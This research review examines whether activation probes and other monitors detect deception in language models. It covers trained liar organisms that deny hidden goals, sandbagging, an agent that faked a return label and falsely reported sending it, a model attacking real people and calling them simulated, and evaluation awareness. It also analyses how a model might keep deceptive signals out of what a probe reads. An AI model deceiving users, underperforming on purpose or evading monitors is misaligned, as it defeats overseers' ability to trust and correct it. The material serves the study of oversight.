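Most early tests used models that researchers had told to lie. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute wanted to know whether detectors also work on models that learned to lie in training.

The first experiments tested instructed lies. Each model received trivia questions it could answer correctly, with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying for reasons such as pressure or role-play. The experiments covered 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All the detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

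Cooney and colleagues then built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Some believed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. Others made up citations on AI safety, promoted themselves, or deliberately did badly at maths questions in English. Each organism mentioned its hidden behaviour in its chain of thought but denied it when asked. To build one, they described the behaviour in a prompt, collected the model's responses, had another model tidy them up, and trained the original model on the results without the prompt.

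The next table compares median figures for instructed lies and the organisms' lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest answers that it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5. Cooney and colleagues set every threshold in the table at 1% on Alpaca.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, organisms |
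|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style linear probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The third detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers rather than its activations. For the fourth, GPT-5.5 Pro read the chain of thought and achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. The comparison favours this fourth detector because the researchers had chosen organisms whose reasoning revealed their deception.

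The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the instructions for the gender secret but did not train it. The Apollo-style probe did no better than chance on this model either, so it had trouble with this kind of lie whether the lie came from training or instructions. The follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed model, which suggests that training caused its lower accuracy on the model organism.

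Half of the lying prompts told the model to keep up the lie when challenged, and the model organisms had learned to deny their behaviour. These models were concealing their behaviour from a questioner rather than from a probe, and Cooney and colleagues list the lack of any pressure on the detectors among the study's limitations.

### A much larger training set

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, reported far better results four months later. They trained their probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of which contain a falsehood. In nearly all of those, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the label doesn't depend on which model wrote the transcript. About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. The first and second answers can each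 be honest or deceptive, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by reacting to suspicious subjects.

The researchers tested the probes on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two collections of tasks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. An agent gets an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions for a harmful side task that the user did not ask for. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and used the probes to score the activations. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions.

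The probes look less impressive when only 1% of innocent steps may set off an alarm. These are the shares of steps that they caught once the side task had begun:

| Agent | Axial, SHADE-Arena | EFC, SHADE-Arena | EFC, BashArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.3% | 73.0% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 29.9% | 29.1% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.2% | 64.5% | 92% |

More complicated probes were not always better. On Nemotron-3 Ultra in SHADE-Arena, the linear ensemble caught 45.6% of the steps, more than any other probe, but on Kimi K3 it caught only 16.4%. The probes did much worse on small models. On Qwen3.5-2B, the best one caught 14% of the steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using innocent steps from the same test, which a developer couldn't do before deployment.

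More training data kept helping. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving when the researchers reached the full size of the training set.

Their other tests used lies that no reader could identify from the transcript. One test used eight organisms, seven made by Cooney and colleagues and one they built themselves. They asked each organism about a hidden goal it had and about goals it didn't have, then removed the chain of thought from the transcripts. Each organism denied having any of these goals, so the probe had to tell true denials from false ones. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with the gender secret, and 0.63 for the one that did badly at maths.

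Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the maths organism doesn't believe it has a hidden goal when someone only asks about one. When the conversation already contained an example of the bad maths, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This fits an earlier finding by Cooney and colleagues that their maths organisms, when given new maths questions, reasoned about underperforming 94% of the time. The organism may call its intention to mind only while doing maths. This explanation is plausible, but it could be given for almost any missed lie, so it needs independent evidence like this each time it is used.

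The eighth organism raises a similar doubt. It steered business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied doing so, but behaved normally with customers on a free plan. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers at a false-positive rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of its denials when free customers asked about the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free customers, one that lacks the goal and so isn't lying. If so, an auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would learn nothing about the persona that has the goal.

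As in the earlier study, the organisms had learned to deny their goals when asked. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not train any model to evade the probes.

### Why the two studies disagree

Cooney and colleagues concluded that activation detectors transfer poorly to models trained to lie, while Hollinsworth and colleagues, using some of the same models, found that such detectors mostly work. The results probably differ because Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes had more varied training data and read more layers and tokens. Cooney and colleagues trained their follow-up probe on questions about which country a city is in, and it read a single layer at a single token.

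But better probes can't be the whole explanation, because Hollinsworth and colleagues got similar results with a method that uses no probe. After the follow-up question, this method compares how likely the model is to admit to a lie with how likely it is to deny it. Its median AUROC on the eight organisms was 0.913, slightly above the axial probe's 0.908. Most of the organisms' lies were therefore easy to detect under these conditions, even without the large dataset.

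The choice of test cases probably affected the results. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only false denials that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged and true denials that it didn't flag. In the earlier study, a similar monitor had a balanced accuracy of only 0.82, so that study's test cases included many that the monitor got wrong. Filtering out such cases removes wrong labels, but it may also remove lies that are hard to detect.

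The studies also measured success differently. Cooney and colleagues emphasised balanced accuracy at a threshold fixed in advance on Alpaca, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasised AUROC, which needs no threshold. On the organisms, the Apollo-style probe was nearly useless as an alarm, with a balanced accuracy of 0.52, but its AUROC was about 0.75, meaning that it ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time. Even by AUROC, though, the later results are much better for most of the organisms.

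The more optimistic study shows that the activations contain information about these lies and that a good method can extract it. The more pessimistic study is a better guide to how an existing probe with a fixed threshold performs on an unfamiliar kind of lying model.

### When a high AUROC hides low recall

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, studied false reports by AI agents doing everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures that still left room for an honest reply. One agent had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. It wrote a text file of its own, gave it the original name and told the user that it had sent the label. The researchers trained a linear probe to detect explicit false claims like this and tested it on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others by Google's Gemini models. Its AUROC was 0.979, but its recall was much less steady:

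| False-positive rate on neutral turns | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

A few high-scoring honest answers are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 honest answers score below every deceptive answer, and that the other 20 score above 80% of the deceptive answers. The AUROC is then 1 − 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.984. If a detector may flag only 10 honest answers, its threshold must fall among those 20, where it catches only 20% of the deceptive answers. If it may flag all 20, it can catch every deceptive answer.

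The 18.9% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 37 deceptive runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues ran Gemini's transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead of Gemini's. Their result therefore can't show whether Gemini's own activations would have revealed its deception, and Gemini could have evaded this probe only by choosing different words.

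*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a more extreme case for a monitor with a different target, predicting whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of 38 cases. Gao had required 40 cases for a firm conclusion, so this result is a warning rather than a reliable estimate. Gao makes no claim about attackers who adapt to the monitor.

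False alarms also add up when a monitor checks an agent at every step. If each innocent step has a probability p of setting off the alarm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The runs by Qwen3.5-397B in SHADE-Arena averaged about 31 steps. With a false alarm rate of 1% per step, about 27% of innocent runs of that length would set off an alarm if false alarms were independent. The true figure is probably lower because false alarms tend to cluster in the same runs. Repeated checks also improve detection, since a monitor that misses one step of a long side task may catch the next. A developer therefore can't tell from per-step rates how many runs a monitor would catch or how many innocent runs someone would have to review.

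Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of harmless data. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The same formula gives 299 cases for a rate of 1%. Having enough cases lets the developer set a threshold, but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any deception.

### What counts as an example of deception

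All these figures depend on correct labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack reliable examples of the deception that matters most, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal.

Behaviour can mislead people without being meant to. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. To test this, researchers would have to change what Alice seems to believe and see whether the model changes its approach. A detector that catches reflexive behaviour might miss strategic deception, or vice versa.

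Role-play makes labelling harder still. Researchers often get a model to deceive by having it play a fictional character, and it is unclear whether the model then intends to mislead anyone or is just following instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier linear probes on characters who hold false beliefs and reports failures on role-play. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts what the model said elsewhere may be sincere, in which case a probe is correct not to flag it.

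Cooney and colleagues found evidence of these problems in existing tests. They examined seven families of open model organisms and saw little evidence that most of them believed anything different from what they said. Many were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when describing itself. Without any special training, it confessed to four traits it didn't have on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. They also had a model check one set of supposed lies in which Llama had answered questions about dangerous subjects incorrectly. The checker disagreed with the answer key on 34% of them.

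Later researchers have mostly responded by choosing a narrower target. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements that the model believes to be false and set aside intent. This makes labelling easier, but it leaves out deception through true but misleading statements and still requires knowing what the model believes. In one test, they asked a model the same question ten times, kept the question only if all ten answers agreed, and then used a hint to push the model towards a different answer. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a lie-detection competition whose organisers also established what models believed by asking them questions repeatedly without pressure.

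Other studies use lies that models tell without special training. Some Chinese models repeat official positions on political questions under some conditions and answer truthfully under others. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Anthropic used fine-tuned models as detectors instead of probes. It collected models' own lies in 12 settings, trained the same models to recognise lies from half of the settings, and tested them on the rest, which checks whether a detector can handle unfamiliar lies.

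Cooney and colleagues tested for beliefs by checking whether they affected the models' answers. They asked the organism that believed the user was a woman to translate a sentence into French. The grammar depended on the speaker's gender, and the organism used the feminine forms. Across such questions, the gender organisms built on the newer Qwen model acted on their supposed belief 78% of the time. This is better evidence than a denial alone, but it comes from models that researchers designed to have the belief.

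None of this work fully answers Smith and colleagues' objection. To show that a model is lying, researchers must first show that it believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection, so they can build tests only from lies that some method can already expose. The model organisms in these studies revealed their beliefs in their written reasoning. A model that never revealed its beliefs couldn't be included in such a test, so the results can't show how often a probe would catch it.

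## Whether a probe has the same kind of blind spot

A model that never reveals its beliefs might pass a probe in the way that consistent false readings pass the residual test. The argument that it could has three premises:

1. The residual test ignores errors in some directions, so false data of any size pass if they stay within those directions.
2. A linear probe ignores almost every direction in a model's activations.
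3. A model can deceive while confining the telltale changes in its activations to directions that the probe ignores.

For a linear grid, the column-space result proves the premise about the residual test. The premise about the probe follows from how the probe computes its score. The premise about the model is much less certain, because a model can't set its activations as freely as an intruder can set a meter reading.

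No published work appears to compare activation monitors with power-grid state estimators. The closest work applies other parts of control theory, the mathematics of steering and monitoring systems that change over time. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that control theory should be central to AI alignment research. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) studies whether someone can work out a language model's internal states from its output. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) gives conditions for safely monitoring an untrusted learned controller in a mobile network when an attacker falsifies some of the measurements, but its monitor reads sensors, not activations. In alignment research, the problem most similar to a falsified meter reading is sensor tampering, the subject of the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently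 distinguish different mechanisms?* One of its examples is the Fermat test for prime numbers, which some composite numbers also pass.

### What each detector ignores

In the 300-bus test grid that Liu and colleagues used, raising all 300 voltage angles by the same amount changes no reading. So there are 299 independent ways, not 300, for the 1,122 readings to be wrong but still agree with each other. The residual test can detect errors only in the other 823 dimensions.

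A linear probe's score depends on only one direction, the one its weights define. On a layer with 8,192 numbers per token, as in Llama 3.3 70B, changes along the 8,191 directions perpendicular to it don't affect the score. In the earlier example with two activations per token, the weights were 2 and −1, and the activations (3, 1) and (4, 3) both scored 3.5. They differ by (1, 2), which adds 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 to the score. Adding any multiple of (1, 2) leaves the score unchanged, just as adding any multiple of (6, 0, 6) leaves the residual of the three-meter substation unchanged.

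The residual test thus checks 73% of the dimensions of its input, and the probe about 0.01%. This doesn't show that the probe is easier to pass, partly because having fewer conditions to meet doesn't necessarily make them easier to meet. False data must meet 823 conditions to leave the residual unchanged, but an attacker who controls the right four meters can meet them all. A model may have no way to meet the one condition required to pass the probe.

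It also matters which directions a detector ignores. The 299 directions that the residual test ignores are exactly the ones that shift the estimate without changing the residual, so an attacker can use them to mislead the operators. Researchers choose a probe's single direction because deceptive and honest text differ along it. Lies don't change activations at random. In the two-activation example, the average for deceptive text differs from the average for honest text by (2, −1), which lies entirely along the direction that the probe reads. By contrast, a random change to 8,192 activations would have only about 1% of its length along the probe's direction, whereas a random error in the grid's readings would have about 86% of its length in the residual.

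How much a probe ignores would matter a great deal if an adversary could set every activation, because it could then produce any probe score. Nonlinear probes would have a similar weakness, since any detector that reduces thousands of numbers to one score must give many different sets of activations the same score. So the comparison with power grids depends less on how much a probe ignores than on how freely a model can change its activations.

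### When no linear probe can work

If one probe doesn't use the direction in which honest and deceptive text differ, developers can train another that does. But another linear probe can't help if the two kinds of text have the same average activations. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), a paper on removing information about a concept from a model's activations, proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess in that case, and that some linear classifier can in every other case.

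Suppose that the classes are honest and deceptive text, with average activations μ_H and μ_D. For a probe with weights w, the difference between the two average scores is

w·μ_D − w·μ_H = w·(μ_D − μ_H)

If the averages are equal, this difference is zero for every choice of w. The theorem covers classifiers trained to minimise a convex penalty, such as the one used in logistic regression. For these penalties, scores that vary around an average have an average penalty at least as high as a constant score equal to that average. So if both classes have the same average score, the classifier can't do better than a constant. If the averages differ, some linear classifier does better.

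Like the column-space result, this gives the exact condition under which a kind of detector fails. False data leave the residual unchanged when a = Hc, and linear classifiers can't learn to detect deception when μ_D − μ_H = 0.

The column-space result, however, applies to one set of readings and one fixed test, while the erasure theorem applies to averages over many texts and covers every linear classifier. For a single probe that developers never retrain, the average scores match whenever w·(μ_D − μ_H) = 0, which is a much weaker condition.

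Suppose honest text averages (1, 3) in the two-activation example, and a new kind of deceptive text averages (2, 5). The old probe scores both averages at −2.5. A new probe trained on examples of both, with weights (1, 2) and no constant, would score them at 7 and 12. Retraining therefore makes evasion much harder, but it requires labelled examples of the new deception, which are difficult to get.

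*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of image models, also describes limits to the theorem. Averages that are equal in the data used to calculate them may differ in new data, and a nonlinear classifier may succeed even when the averages are equal. Suppose honest text always produces (1, 1) or (3, 3), and deceptive text (1, 3) or (3, 1), each equally often. Both classes average (2, 2), so a linear classifier has nothing to learn, but a classifier that checks whether the two numbers match would never make a mistake.

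A linear score can still rank cases usefully when the averages match. Suppose four honest answers score 0, 0, 0 and 4, and four deceptive answers score 1 each. Both groups average 1, but the deceptive answer scores higher in 12 of the 16 honest-deceptive pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An alarm with its threshold at 0.5 would flag all four deceptive answers and only one honest answer. "Beating a constant guess" in the theorem therefore refers to the training penalty, not the number of correct alarms. Equal averages stop linear training from finding anything, but an alarm like this one still flags deception more often than honest text, so equal averages don't make deception stealthy.

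He and colleagues also show that averages can match overall but differ within groups. A lie might raise some activation when the subject is maths and lower it by the same amount when the subject is history. The overall averages would match, but a separate probe for each subject could still detect the lie. In experiments on face photographs, they made the averages for one attribute equal across all the images. With all four models they tested, the attribute was still detectable among images that shared some other attribute. A developer who found no linear probe that worked on a mixed collection of text would therefore have reason to try narrower collections.

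### Signatures and disagreements

The residual test doesn't need examples of faults or attacks, and it raises an alarm at any large disagreement, including one with a cause nobody has seen before. A probe detects a learned signature, so it can miss a lie that doesn't resemble those in its training data, even if nobody has tried to hide anything.

For example, in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations in role-playing scenarios and tested it on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Its AUROC was 0.606, only a little better than guessing. A probe trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869 using only the 100 directions in which activations had varied most in the role-playing data, so those directions contained far more information about sandbagging than the first probe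 had picked up.

They then kept the role-playing examples but restricted the probe to 14 of those 100 directions, and its AUROC rose to 0.832. The original probe had put too much weight on features specific to role-play. The researchers used labelled sandbagging examples to choose the 14 directions, so a developer couldn't expect the same result on an unfamiliar kind of deception. When a language model chose directions from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, without seeing any sandbagging examples, the AUROC was only 0.662.

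A probe can also learn the wrong signature without its training results revealing the problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes two probes for Llama 3.1 8B, both trained only on conversations that called for honesty, where the truth and the expected answer are the same. Both had perfect accuracy on new conversations of that kind, but on a set of conversations that called for deception, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

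A probe that has learned the wrong signature may improve with more varied training examples, if the information is still in the activations. No training data could help the grid's residual test, because false readings that agree with each other are identical to readings that a real state of the grid could produce.

A probe for lies has nothing to detect if the model isn't lying. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that deception probes depend on a conflict between what a model believes and what it says, and reports that they largely missed a model trained to treat its harmful behaviour as justified. Such a model may not be concealing anything, so the probe hasn't necessarily made a mistake, but developers would need a different detector to catch the harm.

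Some activation monitors work more like the residual test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary text, then measures the gap between the two models' activations on new prompts. The gap should be close to zero when the suspect behaves normally and large when a prompt sets off a hidden behaviour, so the method doesn't need examples of that behaviour. However, the reference is learned from data rather than derived from physics, so if the ordinary text included prompts that set off the hidden behaviour, the reference would learn to reproduce that too, and the gap would shrink.

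### Activations have to produce the behaviour

An intruder who changes a meter reading from 30 to 36 megawatts doesn't change the power on the line. The false number only has to mislead the estimator. But a model's activations are part of the computation that produces its words. Each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as input, so a change that lowers a probe's score also changes the input to later layers.

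A model that hid a lie from a linear probe would therefore have to satisfy two conditions at once:

w·h + b < t and g(h) = the lie

Here h is the list of activations, t is the alarm threshold and g is the part of the model that turns those activations into words. The column-space result has no equivalent of the second condition. The undetectable attack on the plant is more similar, because it also has to work within the system's own dynamics.

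Evading one detector is also easier than evading every detector. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) makes this point about physical plants, where one type of detector may catch an attack that another misses. Similarly, a probe on one layer may detect a lie that a probe on another layer misses.

A model can't give a probe false activations. Liu, Soatto and colleagues treat a language model as a system whose state is the text so far. The weights and the full text determine the activations, so anyone who has both can recompute them. A developer can do this even when the text includes a hidden system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), but someone who can't see the prompt can't. A model can therefore change what a probe reads only by writing different text, or by having learned in training to process the same material differently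 in some contexts. Whether current models can do this on purpose is an empirical question.

This is why results about falsified sensors don't transfer directly. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* proves that if an attacker controls q sensors, a monitor can be sure of the system's state only if the readings would still determine it with any 2q sensors removed. The number is 2q rather than q because the monitor doesn't know which sensors are false. If two meters on feeder A read 30 and 36 and one may be false, nobody can tell which, but a third meter settles the matter. The theorem assumes that the attacker can write any value to the sensors it controls. A model computes every activation that the probe reads, so the probe would have no reading to rely on if the model could do the same, but a model can't write arbitrary values to its activations.

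In slides on attacks against control systems, Bruno Sinopoli groups an attacker's capabilities into knowledge of the system, the ability to read its data and the ability to disrupt it. The table uses similar headings to compare a model that hides deception with the two kinds of grid attack.

| | False meter readings | Attack on the plant | Model hiding deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the detector reads | Falsified reports of an unchanged grid | Accurate reports of a changed grid | The model's actual activations |
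| Who could alter it | An intruder with access to meters or data links | An intruder with access to equipment | The model, through what it writes and what it has learned to compute |
| What they must know | The current measurement matrix | How the plant responds over time | To hide on purpose, roughly what the probe detects |
| What constrains them | The readings must agree | The plant's dynamics must keep the change out of the readings | The activations must still produce the deception |

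A model is unusual in that it produces the whole signal but may have very little information about the detector. A grid attacker who knows the measurement matrix can run the residual test in advance, whereas a model in ordinary use has access to neither the probe's weights nor its score.

### How much room a model has

Some alignment researchers think a deceptive model would find it very difficult to manipulate a probe's output, even if it knew someone was probably probing it. The model's lack of feedback supports this view, as does an argument Belrose and colleagues make about concept erasure. If a model uses a concept, its activations must carry information about that concept, and a powerful enough classifier could read it. So a model that keeps track of its own lie to stay consistent can't remove every trace of the lie from its activations.

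The same argument exposes a weakness in Haralambiev's theoretical case, a proof that no efficient probe can detect harmful behaviour if its trigger is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. The proof gives the probe no advantage over an outsider who sees only the prompts. But the model stores the secret part of the trigger rule in its weights and must work out whether the rule applies before it can act on it. The answer must therefore be in the activations at some point, though a particular probe may not be able to read it.

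Others think that large models have enough spare capacity to hide things. Liu, Soatto and colleagues note that infinitely many internal states could lead a model to choose the same word. They also mention a concern that models with up to trillions of weights, most of which carry little information after training, could conceal instructions, although they knew of no such incident. A model could also use a concept in a form that linear probes can't read, as in the example where all that matters is whether two numbers match. So a model could in principle hide deception from a simple probe, but this doesn't show that any model has found a way to do so, or that it could without getting worse at deceiving.

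Whether a probe has this blind spot depends largely on what it detects. Smith and colleagues point out that a probe will generalise only if something consistent happens inside the model whenever it deceives, which might be a necessary part of the deception or only a side effect. They compare probing to questioning a suspect, which works to the extent that people are more likely to feel stress when they lie, though they can lie without it. If a probe detects the model's equivalent of stress, the model could lose that signal and deceive as well as before, whereas hiding something the deception needs would make the deception worse. There may also be no shared mechanism, in which case a probe that works on one kind of deception could fail on another even if the model doesn't try to evade it.

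Researchers could test whether what a probe reads is necessary for deception or only a side effect by removing it and checking whether the model still deceives just as well. Belrose and colleagues ran a similar experiment on grammar, removing part-of-speech information from every layer to measure how much language models relied on it. Yoo and Skapars haven't tested their directions this way, which they list as a limitation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* also leaves open whether the model uses the information its probes recovered.

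## What a model gains from knowing that it is observed

A model with enough spare capacity to hide deception from a probe would still need a reason to hide it and some idea of how. Researchers often describe models as "aware" of being observed, but this can mean that a model recognises it may be watched, knows what the detector measures, or can change what the detector reads.

An attacker on a power grid can assume that the readings are checked, because checking them is a routine part of running a grid. The difficulty lies in knowing the current measurement matrix, controlling enough readings, passing the control centre's other checks and causing an error that is useful to the attacker. For a model, knowing what a probe measures corresponds to knowing the matrix, and being able to change its activations corresponds to controlling the meters. A model that only suspects it is being observed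 has neither that knowledge nor that ability.

### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test. In December 2026, AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave.

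A model may suspect that a scenario is a test without concluding that it is one or recognising a monitor. Many tests check only what a model does, and a probe can run on an ordinary conversation outside any test. According to 凤凰网科技's account of AISI's findings, models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored, so the suspicion can still matter.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives evidence that models don't always state their suspicions. If so, the 96% figure is more worrying, because researchers can't rely on what models say to find those cases and set them aside. A natural language autoencoder translates activations into sentences. To build one, researchers make three copies of a model. They leave the first unchanged and record its activations, train the second to explain each activation in writing, and train the third to reconstruct the activation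 from that explanation alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the better the explanation scores. Nobody has to label the activations, which is useful because nobody knows the correct labels.

Anthropic applied the method to tests of Claude and to real conversations whose users had agreed to let the company train on them:

| Setting | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
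| Test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a public test of programming ability | 26% |
| Real conversations | Under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, Claude never said that it suspected a test. In another test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. In some runs it neither blackmailed the engineer nor mentioned a test, but an explanation of its activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

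These explanations can be wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text Claude had processed. Researchers can catch an error like that by checking the transcript, but they can't check a claim about Claude's reasoning in the same way, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The low rate in real conversations is some reassurance that the method doesn't find suspicion everywhere. But everyday conversations differ from coding tests in many ways besides being real, so real coding work would be a fairer comparison.

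A separate experiment shows that the explanations do carry information. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation and asked an auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

### What the suspicion is worth

A model's suspicion that it is being tested acts as a detector of tests, with its own recall and false-positive rate. AISI's 96% is the recall. If the model also considered that it might be in a test in 96% of real conversations, it couldn't use the suspicion to distinguish the two, and its behaviour in tests would be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. If the rate in real conversations were 1%, the model could behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. AISI's figure alone is therefore not enough to judge how well a test result predicts the model's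 behaviour outside tests.

Models sometimes mistake a real situation for a simulated one. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so its talk of simulation may have been a rationalisation rather than a belief that guided it. The researchers advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

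A model with 96% recall would also fail to recognise 4% of tests as possible tests. If it misbehaved in every test it missed, and the misses were independent, it would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) of misbehaving at least once in 50 tests. Someone would still have to notice the misbehaviour, and the misses may not be independent, since a model might overlook only tests of one particular kind.

Suspicion alone only lets a model refrain from misbehaving when it might be monitored. That can defeat a test, because there is then no misbehaviour to find. But if a probe screens every conversation, a model that always refrained under possible monitoring would never deceive anyone. To deceive under such a probe and stay hidden, the model needs the equivalents of the grid attacker's knowledge and control.

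### How awareness can confound a deception probe

Evaluation awareness can also make a deception probe look better or worse than it is, even if the model never tries to evade it. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell whether Llama 3.3 70B was processing a test or a real request. Apollo Research used the same model for its deception probe. The chosen evaluation-awareness probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on a separate set of examples, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone.

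They then ran this probe on four sets of deception tests. It classified most of the prompts in three of them as test-like:

| Deception tests | Prompts that looked like tests |
|---|---|
| Insider trading | 100% |
| Sandbagging | 94% |
| Role-playing | 81% |
| AI Liar | 37% |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AI Liar scored lower because its prompts are short and describe realistic situations. The insider-trading and sandbagging tests used scripted conversations, and the deceptive scripts also tended to look more like tests than the honest ones did. The researchers want more evidence before drawing a firm conclusion.

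Suppose that 90% of the deceptive answers in a collection of tests look test-like, compared with 60% of the honest answers in the same tests and 5% of ordinary conversations. A detector that measures only whether a text looks like a test would have an AUROC of 0.925, counting ties as half, when separating the deceptive answers from ordinary conversations. Its AUROC would be 0.65 when separating them from the honest answers, so this second comparison removes most of the confound but not all of it. The detector would be useless in real use, where deception doesn't look like a test.

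A deception probe could learn this signal in training without anyone noticing. That may be partly why Apollo Research's probe gave higher scores to honest answers in deception tests than to Alpaca replies, though the topic of those answers could also explain the difference.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can mislead researchers in other ways. If the model recognises a test and behaves honestly, a probe that flags nothing is correct, but researchers learn nothing about whether the probe would detect the model deceiving someone it believed to be real. If the model thinks the people in a scenario are fictional, what looks like a lie may be only part of a story, which is the same labelling problem that role-play creates.

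Nguyen and colleagues' probe also has a confound. Prompts that it classified as tests often contained more structured formatting, and it rated maths questions from real users as test-like. It may therefore partly detect the style of a test rather than the model's recognition of one. Another of their experiments raises a similar doubt. They told Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a line about deployment to the prompt restored 83% of the lost accuracy, but pushing the activations along the directions that their probes read restored less than 5%. Those directions apparently captured little of what determined how Llama answered.

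### Finding out what a detector measures

A grid attacker can learn about the measurement matrix by studying the readings, but a language model can't sense a probe. The software copies the model's activations and calculates a score from the copy, which leaves the model's computation unchanged. The model can learn about the probe only from text, from its training, or from consequences such as a blocked answer. A follow-up question like "Did you lie?" reveals something about the monitoring, but developers can ask it in a copy of the conversation, so it never appears in the original.

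Research on whether models can detect interference with their activations mostly studies changes to the activations rather than observation of them. In *concept injection*, researchers add the pattern of numbers that represents a concept to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices anything. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that Claude models sometimes noticed an injected concept and named it correctly, but calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best.

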